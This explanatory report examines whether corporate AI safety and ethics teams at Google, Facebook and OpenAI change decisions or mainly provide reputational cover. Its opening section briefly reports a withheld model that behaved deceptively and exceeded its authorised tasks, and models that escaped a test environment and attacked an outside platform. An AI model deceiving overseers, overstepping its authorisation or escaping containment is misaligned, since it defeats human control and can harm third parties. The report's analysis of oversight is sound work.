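# Corporate AI safety teams: do they reduce risk or serve as reputational cover?

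## What an AI safety team is and how to tell whether it matters

An AI safety team is a group of employees whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of their own company's AI models. These risks include models that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and models that act outside their instructions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable models, all employ such people. The three companies also publish safety frameworks, which specify which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. Companies set up safety teams under pressure from their own staff, governments, investors and the public, and critics suspect that many of the teams exist for show. The question is whether these teams change what a company trains and releases or mainly make the company look responsible.

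OpenAI's conduct in 2026 could suggest either that its safety staff are powerful or that they are not. On 28 September the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had shown the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Yet two months earlier OpenAI had reorganised the staff who assess such risks. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which studied catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but nobody disputes that responsibility for biological and cyber risks now lies with senior staff inside separate teams.

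### Who can stop what

The phrase "safety team" covers groups with very different powers. Safety researchers look for ways to make models behave as intended, or to see what a model is doing. Some study the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer, because it offers clues to how the model reached its result. Their work can shape how the company trains its next system, but they cannot block a training run if the people in charge of it ignore their methods.

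Evaluation teams test a particular model for dangerous abilities or bad conduct, usually before release. OpenAI's Preparedness team did this and also designed ways to contain the dangers it found. Evaluators' findings should be the basis for the release decision, and they provide much of the material for the system card, the safety report that a company publishes with a model. Whether evaluators can stop a release depends on the company's rules. If no rule makes a bad result binding, the company can release the model anyway.

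Policy teams draft the safety framework and deal with governments. Their influence comes early, when they can write precise rules that constrain the company before anyone knows which models will be affected. They have little influence over the outcome once a launch is near and people are arguing about whether a rule applies.

The power to say no usually belongs to a governance body, which is a committee, board or officer that uses evidence of risk to advise or decide on training and release. That power is real only if the company has a release gate, a point that a model may not pass until a named person or body approves it. Without a gate, the governance body can only advise. Even with one, it relies on evaluators for its information, and if it meets only before launches, it meets too late to prevent earlier problems. A launch review could not have prevented the incident in July 2026, when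 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

### Why companies create such teams

The obvious reason for a company to set up an AI safety team is that it sees a hazard and wants people to deal with it. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations generally also adopt formal structures because law, public opinion and the professions treat them as proper. Formal structure means the offices, departments and programmes on an organisation chart, and the goals and policies that link them. Earlier theories held that organisations build it to coordinate work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan argued that having the expected departments also gives an organisation legitimacy, which brings money, support and a better chance of survival, whether or not the departments improve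 its work.

Safety departments are one of their examples. Once society expects firms to have them, a firm without one looks negligent. A firm also needs No Smoking signs, "regardless of their enforcement", because a building without them could bring charges of negligence and, at worst, be closed by the state. Another example is the corporate economist, whose analyses may not be read or believed but still help managers show that they decided prudently when a plan fails. An AI company could use a thick file of model evaluations in the same way at a congressional hearing.

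Meyer and Rowan expected appearances to matter most where outsiders cannot easily judge the product. They observed that customers and governments can inspect a car, but that it is harder to discredit a school by examining its graduates. A safety team is more like the school than the car factory, because outsiders cannot easily see the accidents it prevents.

AI companies feel this pressure from several sides. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, place the growth of in-house ethics work in the "techlash" of the late 2010s, when public trust in technology companies fell and Congress called their executives to testify. Employees are another source of pressure. The podcast host Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies fear their staff will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire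 and keep talent. Meyer and Rowan described the same mechanism decades earlier, arguing that an organisation that lacks the expected structures strengthens its internal dissidents. They also thought that prestigious structures made loans and investments easier to get.

All this gives a company reason to build the structure even if it is empty, but does not show that it is. Organisation theorists call the gap that may result "decoupling". Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two forms. In policy–practice decoupling, a rule exists but people do not follow it, as when they smoke beneath a No Smoking sign. In means–ends decoupling, people follow the rule but it fails to produce the intended result, as when a school's teachers all teach a new reading programme as written and the pupils read no better than before.

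Bromley and Powell considered the gap between means and ends the more common and the more consequential of the two. They argued that organisations that cannot tell whether their efforts work become more complex internally, constantly reform themselves and often divert resources from their core goals. Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, added that the problem is prevalent where practices, causes and performance are hard to understand. AI safety fits that description about as well as any field does. Outsiders may catch a company skipping a test that its own framework promised, but if the company runs the test as promised and it misses a dangerous ability, they will find that much harder to discover, and the company itself may not know.

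A gap between policy and practice doesn't prove bad faith either. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews in and around 17 multinational corporations and found that firms under identical pressures developed such gaps in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned.

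### From a finding to less harm

For a safety team to reduce risk, it must find a problem, someone with power must hear about it, a decision must change as a result, and the change must lower harm. Suppose, for illustration, that each step succeeded 70% of the time, independently of the others. Even though each step would usually succeed, only about a quarter of the problems would end in less harm (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24).

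A team can fail to find a problem because it tests for the wrong thing, gets the model too late or lacks the staff. Reorganisation also does damage. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed said that constant reshuffling cut them off from institutional knowledge and from the colleagues they relied on. Constantin says that since OpenAI's changes in July, no single team has a full view of the risks. That would matter if a danger came from a combination of abilities, such as moderate skill in biology and a talent for evading monitors, because each specialist would see only one ability and judge it acceptable.

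Product teams may listen to a safety team's concerns without acting on them. Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with current and former responsible AI workers at technology companies. These workers described product teams as largely agreeable, with colleagues saying they were happy to help. But the companies were organised around launches, and concerns that might have delayed one were liable to go unaddressed. Workers who kept raising such concerns took on considerable personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds.

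Concerns seem most likely to be lost after they are heard but before a decision is made. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics in industry, and examines separately whether they got new practices adopted and whether those practices changed products. Staff often succeeded in establishing review steps, documentation and reusable tools, but these changed products much less reliably. The ethics staff had no authority over products, depended on leaders' support, struggled to convey harms that had not yet happened, and had different goals and timetables from the product teams. They made progress when they could present a concern as a matter of regulation or product quality, while other concerns tended to stall. Ali and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they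 had made recommendations that were never carried out. Most of this evidence concerns ethics staff with little formal power, so a safety team backed by a release gate may well do better.

Finally, a changed decision may not reduce harm. The company might add a filter that users learn to evade within a week. Or it might withhold a model from the public, but its own engineers keep using it or a competitor launches an equally dangerous one a month later.

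### Six features that show where the chain will break

*Authority* is what the unit may decide for itself, in particular whether it can halt a training run or block a release, or can only advise. *Reporting line* is whom its head answers to. A safety chief who answers to the executive in charge of shipping the model must report problems to the person with the most to lose from them. One who answers to the board avoids that conflict but may be further from the work and learn of problems later. People can disagree about whether a particular reporting line is good. When OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president for both research and safety in July 2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in model and launch decisions, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.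 A sceptic would answer that the same person is now responsible for both safety and research progress.

*Resources* means people, money, time before a launch, and the computing power needed to run experiments on large models. *Access to information* means being able to see the models, training data, incident reports, and plans. A team that sees only finished models has no say over designs that would make the next one harder to monitor.

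*Protection for dissent* is whether an employee can object, inside or outside the company, and keep their job. *Outside check* is whether anyone independent sees enough to contradict the company and is free to do so. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, shows how closely both can be tied to access. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had argued for more outside scrutiny. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, placed researchers inside OpenAI in a pilot and said the company redacted some of the findings METR could share.

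### What counts as evidence

Anyone who counts headlines will overestimate how often safety teams fail, because their failures are more visible than their successes. Reporters cover resignations and dissolved teams. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026), for example, presented the July departure as the latest in a long line. When an engineer persuades a colleague to drop a dataset, it doesn't make the news, and often there is no record of it.

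Companies bias the public record in the opposite direction, since they choose which successes to announce. The public knows why OpenAI held back Astra because OpenAI explained it. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not identify which two. Selection also affects academic interviews. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many who declined cited non-disclosure agreements.

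A deeper difficulty is that nobody can see what a company would have released, and when, without its safety team. OpenAI might not have launched Astra in October even with no safety staff, because an assistant that misreports its own work and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and paying customers would have noticed. Researchers who study diversity offices can compare hundreds of firms before and after they create one, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and no comparable group of them without safety staff.

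A safety team may be a purely symbolic structure, an office that signals compliance whether or not it changes conduct. The strength of any evidence that the team works is the probability of seeing that evidence if the team does work, divided by the probability of seeing it if the team is symbolic. For headcount and published principles the ratio is close to one, because a company that wanted only the reputation would also hire staff and publish principles. A delayed or cancelled release is stronger evidence when the company gives up revenue or its lead over a rival. The strongest evidence is a record showing that the product side wanted to go ahead and the safety side prevailed. A record of executives overruling the safety side is equally strong evidence in the other direction. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for a similar shift in research on corporate responsibility,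 from whether companies carry out their activities to how those activities affect society and the environment.

Evidence that a company wanted cover does not settle whether its safety team reduces risk, because a programme's effect can differ from the motive for adopting it. Dobbin and Kalev (2017), in *Are Diversity Programs Merely Ceremonial?*, point out that an executive who wanted to adopt a useless programme would have to know which programmes are useless, and hardly anyone does. Diversity managers and taskforces, which other scholars had described as largely symbolic, proved highly effective. An AI company may likewise found a safety team to look more careful than it is, a practice called safetywashing, and end up employing people who take the job seriously and have access to the test results. Sincere support does not guarantee success either. Diversity training had committed advocates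 among women executives and civil rights litigators, but Dobbin and Kalev report that it did not work.

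## Ethics and integrity teams at Google and Facebook, 2018–2023

The first well-known corporate AI safety teams worked on biased algorithms, surveillance and misinformation rather than biological weapons. Google and Facebook each had one by 2018, but by early 2021 Google had parted with both leaders of its team and Facebook had split its team up.

### Google: the principles, the council and the paper

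In spring 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for which the company had developed AI to analyse drone footage. A protest letter drew more than 4,000 signatures, according to Digital Trends' *Google done weaponizing A.I., will still work with military and governments*. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that dozens of workers then resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles.

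The principles committed Google to AI that was socially beneficial, did not create or reinforce bias and remained accountable to people. They also ruled out some uses, including many kinds of weapons and surveillance. Pichai called them concrete standards, but CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that he did not specify how Google would be held accountable for following them. In 2025, Google dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance. Two senior executives quoted in TweakTown's *Google backpedals on promise to not create AI for use in weapons* defended the change by arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help support national security. The firmest result of 2018 was therefore the end of the Maven contract, which employees won by signing letters and resigning, without any ethics unit.

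Google next tried to add an outside check, announcing an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) said that the members would meet four times that year, consider hard questions such as facial recognition, and publish a report on their discussions. He did not offer them a vote on any product or promise them access to Google's data or staff.

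Within a week of Google announcing its AI advisory council, one member had declined the invitation, Time reported. Thousands of employees were circulating a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. They objected to her comments about transgender people and immigration, according to *Google pulls plug on AI, tech advisory board* in Becker's Hospital Review. Google ended the council nine days after announcing it and said it would find other ways of getting outside opinions. Google's ethics researchers had no such council to turn to when they fell out with management twenty months later.

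Those researchers belonged to the Ethical AI team, which Margaret Mitchell had founded and then led jointly with Timnit Gebru. Gebru was known for a 2018 study in which facial-recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time but made almost no mistakes with white men. Mitchell was the lead author of the paper that proposed model cards, short documents that state what a model is for and how well it performs for different groups of people. The team did research and could criticise a Google model in print, but nothing public suggests that it could stop one from being released.

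In 2020 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues wrote a paper about the dangers of large language models, the technology behind Google's search engine. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) summarises the draft. The researchers' first concern was the energy used in training. They cited an estimate that one especially energy-intensive training method would emit 284 metric tons of carbon dioxide, about as much as five American cars over their lifetimes. They also warned that training datasets had grown too large to document, so nobody could properly check them for racist or sexist language. They argued that companies were focusing their research on models that manipulate language profitably, at the expense of systems that might understand it. They also warned that people could easily use the models' output to deceive others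 because it read so much like human writing.

Google told the authors to withdraw the paper. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints both sides' accounts in full. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that reviewers from several departments then found that it ignored research on more efficient models and on ways of reducing bias. Gebru wrote that she had alerted the public relations and policy staff before the writing began, had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers, and had heard nothing of substance from the policy staff for two months. She said a senior manager then called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper within about a week. By her account, she could hear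 the objections only if her manager read them to her from a confidential document, and she could not learn who had written them.

The two accounts conflict less than the public quarrel suggested. Gebru could have warned the policy staff months ahead and still have missed the formal deadline. In his own email, Dean wrote that she had demanded the names of everyone he had consulted and their exact feedback, which fits her complaint that Google had withheld both. It is harder to tell whether the scholarly objections were the real reason for the order to retract. According to MIT Technology Review, Gebru's team did mention several efforts to cut costs and measure bias in the draft, but argued that they were not enough. The draft also had 128 references. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive disclosures and never for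 the quality of the literature review. Dean later said the paper raised valid points but had important gaps, according to Gadgets 360. Authors can usually fill gaps by revising. Google instead ordered a retraction and gave the team no chance to answer the reviewers, which looks more like protecting a product than quality control, though the team had given Google a procedural reason to object.

They also disagreed about how she left. Dean said Gebru had threatened to leave unless Google met her conditions, and that the company had accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had not resigned and had promised to respond after her holiday, Information Age reported. Google ended her employment immediately. In an email quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, the company said it had acted so quickly because of a message she had sent to an internal group for women and their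 allies. In it, she had urged colleagues to stop writing diversity documents, because nobody was held accountable for the results, and to seek outside pressure on the company instead. So even by Google's account, the company set her departure date in response to criticism she had shared with colleagues.

More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter, but Google did not reinstate Gebru. Mitchell used an automated script to search her own work email for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The company locked Mitchell's account in January 2021 and dismissed her in February. It said she had broken its security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data outside the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. Google put its responsible-AI researchers under a new head, Marian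 Croak. The paper appeared at an academic conference in March.

The episode showed that Google's managers could stop a critical paper, while the researchers who wrote it had no comparable power over the models it criticised. The team's most lasting contribution was probably the model card, which other developers adopted and which was a forerunner of today's system cards. Model cards require a company to describe its product, and companies agree to that much more easily than to a delay.

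### Facebook: integrity work and the price of engagement

Facebook's civic integrity team worked much closer to the product. The company built up the team after the 2016 US presidential election, in which Russian operatives had used the platform to reach American voters. Samidh Chakrabarti was put in charge. The team's engineers and product managers could design and test changes to the system that ranks what each user sees. However, executives had to approve the changes, and the policy staff who also managed Facebook's relations with governments could object to them.

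Much of what the public knows about what happened to integrity proposals comes from internal documents. Frances Haugen, a Facebook product manager who had worked on civic misinformation, gave thousands of pages of them to the Wall Street Journal and US regulators in 2021. One dispute concerned a 2018 change to Facebook's ranking system that rewarded posts for drawing comments, reactions and reshares. Staff found that posts spread through long chains of reshares carried a disproportionate amount of misinformation and abuse, and they proposed to stop boosting them. In 2020 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, accepted the proposal for political and health content. According to a colleague's memo, he would not extend it to other subjects if that materially reduced the interactions Facebook was trying to increase.

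Executives weakened another proposal before adopting it. Integrity staff outside the civic team wanted to limit the influence of hyperactive users, whose favourite content spread further than that of ordinary users. The Journal reported in 2020 that Zuckerberg approved the idea but told the staff to cut its strength by 80% and asked them not to bring him anything like it again.

Facebook fully adopted a third change, though it took years. From 2017, it had counted an "angry" reaction as worth five likes, which helped provocative posts spread. It lowered the weight in stages, reaching zero in September 2020. The Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were no less active.

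Integrity staff could change the product, but executives judged their ideas by the effect on engagement. The documents Haugen leaked may exaggerate how often the staff lost, because she chose which ones to copy. Zuckerberg said that critics were using them selectively to paint a false picture of the company. He argued that Facebook had no interest in making people angry, since advertisers do not want their ads beside posts that do so. The leak also biases comparisons against Facebook, because a company that never studies its harms has no such documents to leak.

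Facebook dispersed its civic integrity team in December 2020, a month after the presidential election. Haugen said that managers had treated the danger as over once the vote passed without riots. Guy Rosen, the vice president in charge of integrity, denied that Facebook had disbanded the team. He said the company had merged it into a larger central group so that methods developed for elections could be used in other areas, such as health. Rosen's reason is sensible, since a specialist team can be too narrow, but the move also removed the only group devoted entirely to civic harm, weeks before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Nobody can show that an intact team would have made a difference that day.

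### How ethics work stalled

Interviews suggest that workers at other technology companies met the same obstacle. Ali and colleagues spoke to a man they call James, who had been an intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. His team had to prove that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. James never saw anyone prove this, and the company's data systems did little to support the work required. Without proof, the company kept favouring changes that raised engagement.

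The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars, and four of their 25 interviewees worked in machine learning outside ethics, which gave them some outside perspective. They found that most companies based decisions on a few metrics, such as revenue or monthly users, and that employees' careers depended on improving them, but ethics work had no such metric. When ethics workers gave engineers a toolkit for comparing a model's performance across demographic groups, the engineers asked what score would pass, and often neither law nor research provided one. Some ethics workers ended up devising measures instead of fixing products.

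Launch schedules did further damage because product teams often asked for help after training a model and shortly before releasing it, when collecting better data or dropping a feature would have meant missing the launch date. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed a scientist who joined a major launch with three months to go and was told by the product side, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. The scientist also said product teams would not provide a test connection matching what customers used, so the ethics staff had to write scripts to scrape the product from outside.

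Reorganisations also wasted effort. James had three managers in three months and could not find out which projects his predecessors had already tried. Many people who might have consulted an ethics team did not know that one existed. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers from their own networks. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their company, though the sample is far too small to give a rate. Academics had repeatedly criticised one director's part of a large technology firm for racial bias, but he told the researchers that he had never needed the company's fairness team because ethical problems rarely surfaced there.

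This is why the risk of objecting fell on individuals. Raising a problem is a routine part of a reviewer's job when the company requires a review, but without that requirement someone has to choose to interrupt a launch on which colleagues' promotions depend. A worker the researchers call Dave had started his company's AI ethics work and left because he expected to discover a serious problem at the last moment. He would then have had to act as a whistleblower, without protection and often without the seniority to make the decision. Interviewees thought that colleagues who had faced discrimination felt most obliged to speak up, and many cited Gebru as a warning of what could follow.

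### How ethics staff gained influence

A few companies in the study by Ali and colleagues had started to require an impact assessment at the beginning of a project. If the assessment marked the use as sensitive, a committee had to approve it. The workers who described this arrangement mostly liked it because it made raising objections part of the process. At companies without such a rule, staff relied on persuasion. One worker rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product.

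Ahlawat and colleagues give the most detailed account of such tactics. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people, mostly engineers, product managers and researchers, at eight companies. Half worked at social media firms and half at firms selling software to businesses. The study excluded lawyers, policy staff and researchers who never dealt with products. Interviewees found the law the most effective lever. One said that if a single lawyer said regulation required a change, that would override any amount of disagreement from executives.

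Executives also let ethics staff intervene quickly and heavily during crises such as elections, public unrest or press scandals, and some of the changes lasted. One engineer's emergency measure for distinguishing kinds of sensitive content led to a broader project on such content. Other workers put their tests where product teams could not avoid seeing them. At one company, they added a fairness metric to the system engineers used to compare versions of a product on live users, so every team saw the result, though none had to act on it.

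Ethics staff could also win partial concessions by negotiating. In one dispute over a generative AI product, they wanted to block certain sensitive requests that people might misuse. The product team kept the ability to answer them, which it considered a selling point, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

These routes drew more attention to some harms than to others. A product manager working on fairness said that if a problem carried no legal risk and fixing it would clearly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get the work done. Compliance work also displaced other projects, including efforts to explain automated decisions to the people they affected. Some interviewees said that people inside the company had known about faults that made headlines after the release of generative AI products, but that the company had prioritised other work.

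Interviews cannot establish how often ethics staff won disputes, or whether products caused less harm when they did. Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed admitted that they knew little about what product teams finally decided. They could speak because they were anonymous, but this also means that no one can check their stories against launch records or compare a company that had a strong ethics team with one that did not. The people who blocked them might remember the same disputes as cases where they were right to reject weak evidence.

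### The view from the product side

Ethics workers and engineers tend to say that product managers make the decisions. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers, all in the United States and mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product roles in several countries. The product managers thought they were upholding standards that senior management had set rather than making the decisions themselves, and some assumed that a specialist team had already checked for problems. If each group thinks someone else decides, a concern can pass through several sympathetic people without reaching anyone who thinks it is their job to settle it.

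In the survey, 77% said that a lack of clarity about what responsible use meant was a challenge for them or their team, and 37% cited a lack of incentives. About 80% had adopted at least one responsible practice, but they favoured those that needed fewer resources. Some 47% had taken steps to protect private data, while 25% had audited an AI tool and 14% had red-teamed one by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Every practice was more common among respondents who reported committed leaders, stated principles or a company policy on generative AI. Clear incentives were associated with practices that needed more resources, such as audits and bias testing, but had no clear link with protecting data or documenting models.

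In Smith and colleagues' most striking result, the odds of red teaming were 14.44 times as high where a company had a policy on generative AI. They describe this as red teaming being up to fourteen times more likely, but odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If, for example, 5% of people without a policy did red teaming, their odds would be 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 14.44 gives odds of 0.76, or a probability of about 43%. Red teaming would then be between eight and nine times as likely with a policy, which is still a large difference.

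The survey does not show whether the policy caused the testing. A company that already does red teaming may write a policy as a result, or cautious executives may introduce both. Respondents reported their own behaviour, only about half were product managers by title, and many may have used generative AI at work without building it into anything. Google funded the research, and a large Californian technology company circulated the call for interviewees to its employees and partners. Even so, the finding that resource-intensive practices are associated with support from leaders is consistent with what ethics workers said about depending on them.

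Ethics teams depend on company leaders, who can abolish them. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed several people who lost their jobs shortly before or after taking part. At one company, a senior ethics employee was among those laid off, and a colleague continued some of the work as a volunteer. Twitter dismissed almost all of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, which ended the team's public audits of the company's algorithms. In March 2023, Microsoft cut its ethics and society team but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI to write its rules.

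## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its promised computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a new research team, Superalignment, and publicly promised it a fifth of the computing power, or "compute", that the company had secured by then. The ethics staff at Google and Facebook, by contrast, worked with whatever their managers chose to give them. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment ten months later, and people who knew the team's work said the promised compute had never arrived.

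### A four-year plan

OpenAI explained in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that its methods for making models behave relied on human supervision, and that people could not reliably supervise a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any person. The company wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years. The team would first build an automated researcher roughly as good as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to have it do much of the remaining work.

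The plan had three parts. The team would use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone, and study how models apply what they learn on supervised tasks to unsupervised ones. It would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models, which pursued aims their makers did not want, and check whether its methods detected them. OpenAI said a solution would have to convince other machine learning and safety researchers.

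Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that most of the company's previous alignment group joined them, and quotes Leike as saying that 20% of compute "is not a small amount". Nothing public suggests that the team could block a release. Its advantage was that Sutskever sat on the board that oversaw the chief executive.

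### What the team received

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six unnamed people familiar with the team, all of whom said it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team's regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, was far smaller. Researchers could request extra chips between budgets, but executives routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune.

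Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023. That month, Sutskever and other board members voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned after a staff revolt. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, so the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its chips. Another source said the shortage dated from the team's earliest days. If so, OpenAI probably never budgeted for the promise, and Sutskever's absence made an existing problem worse.

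The sources withheld their names because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, and people close to a team tend to take its side. Kahn does not report how often executives refused other teams, so it is unclear whether they treated Superalignment unusually badly. Chips were scarce. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), called compute the scarcest resource in AI and said that more of it would have brought in customers and revenue faster. This scarcity explains why executives were tempted to refuse, but a company reserves a share of a scarce resource so that one group doesn't have to compete for it.

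In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one, a small-scale version of people supervising a machine smarter than they are. But one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, saying he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial. Leike left within days and was much blunter. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes his post that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time. He also said his team had sometimes struggled for compute, publicly supporting what anonymous sources had claimed, though he gave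 no figures.

OpenAI then told the team's remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group and reassigning them. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly thanked Leike and described a different approach to safety, with more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing and less on theoretical work about controlling future ones.

### What 20% could mean

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what it promised, and its announcement worded the commitment in two ways. In the opening lines, just after introducing the team, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it offered "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on superintelligence alignment, and said it expected many teams to contribute.

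The words "to date" limit the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, but they leave unclear whether OpenAI would set aside a fifth of it for all four years or spread a single fifth across them. Some readers missed the July 2023 limit, and the South China Morning Post ran the story under a headline about a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether to expect 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

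Suppose, for example, that OpenAI's computing capacity tripled every year. If C is the amount of computing it could do in the first year, it could do C + 3C + 9C + 27C = 40C over four years.

| Reading of the pledge | First year | Four-year total | Share of all capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of whatever OpenAI has each year | 0.2C | 8C | 20% |
| A fifth of the July 2023 capacity, every year | 0.2C | 0.8C | 2% |
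| A fifth of the July 2023 capacity, spread over four years | 0.05C | 0.2C | 0.5% |

Under the most generous reading of the promise, the researchers would get forty times as much compute as under the least generous. OpenAI's compute did roughly triple each year, according to Friar, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, about 2% of the 2025 figure. Gigawatts measure electricity, and newer chips do more computation per watt, so the share of computation would be smaller still. But the compute OpenAI had "secured" may have included chips it had ordered but not yet received, which would make the original promise larger.

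In the first year, a fifth of current capacity and a fifth of the July 2023 capacity are both 0.2C. If Kahn's sources are right, the team received far less than that, so OpenAI fell short on both readings, at least for the team. Nobody has published the amount, so their account does not show whether the team received 0.05C. If OpenAI meant to deliver most of the compute at the end, it has until July 2027 to do so.

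OpenAI later described the recipients of the computing power more broadly. In July 2024 five US senators asked the company whether it would honour the pledge and what steps it was taking to do so (US Senate, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Altman wrote on social media that at least 20% of computing power would go to safety efforts "across the entire company", and said this was what OpenAI had committed to the previous July (NDTV). He did not say how much OpenAI had provided so far.

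The 2023 announcement partly supports Altman, since it said that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and described its work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional. If that work counts, OpenAI could meet much of the pledge with work it would have done anyway.

To make its pledge verifiable by outsiders, a company would state a quantity, such as a number of chip-hours each quarter, instead of a percentage of a total it keeps private. It would list the projects that qualify and say whether ordered chips count. It would also name who can refuse requests and who hears appeals, since Superalignment apparently had nobody to turn to when executives refused. An outside auditor could then compare the company's usage records with the pledge and publish the result. OpenAI could fairly object that a rigid quota leaves chips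 idle when researchers have no experiment ready, but letting other teams borrow the idle hours and return them later would prevent most of that waste.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

OpenAI broke up another group five months after Superalignment. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding his AGI Readiness team. OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. Fortune (2024) reported that the team's staff would move to other teams, with its economic researchers going to the chief economist.

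In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage said he wanted more independence, more freedom to publish and more time for problems that affect the whole industry. He did not say that OpenAI had forced him out, and he called it an exciting place for many kinds of work. But according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*, he thought that neither the company nor the world was ready for AGI, and he found it hard to be impartial from inside.

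Beebom's *OpenAI Exodus Continues* reported that some of his team's projects would move to Mission Alignment, a new team. Altman had announced a month earlier that Joshua Achiam would lead it. In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had dissolved that team too and transferred its seven employees. OpenAI confirmed the transfers to Ropek (2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*) and described them as routine reorganisation. Achiam became "chief futurist", a role that he said would still serve the aim of AGI benefiting all of humanity (Panda, 2026, *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*). Any project that moved from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment therefore had its team dissolved twice in about sixteen months.

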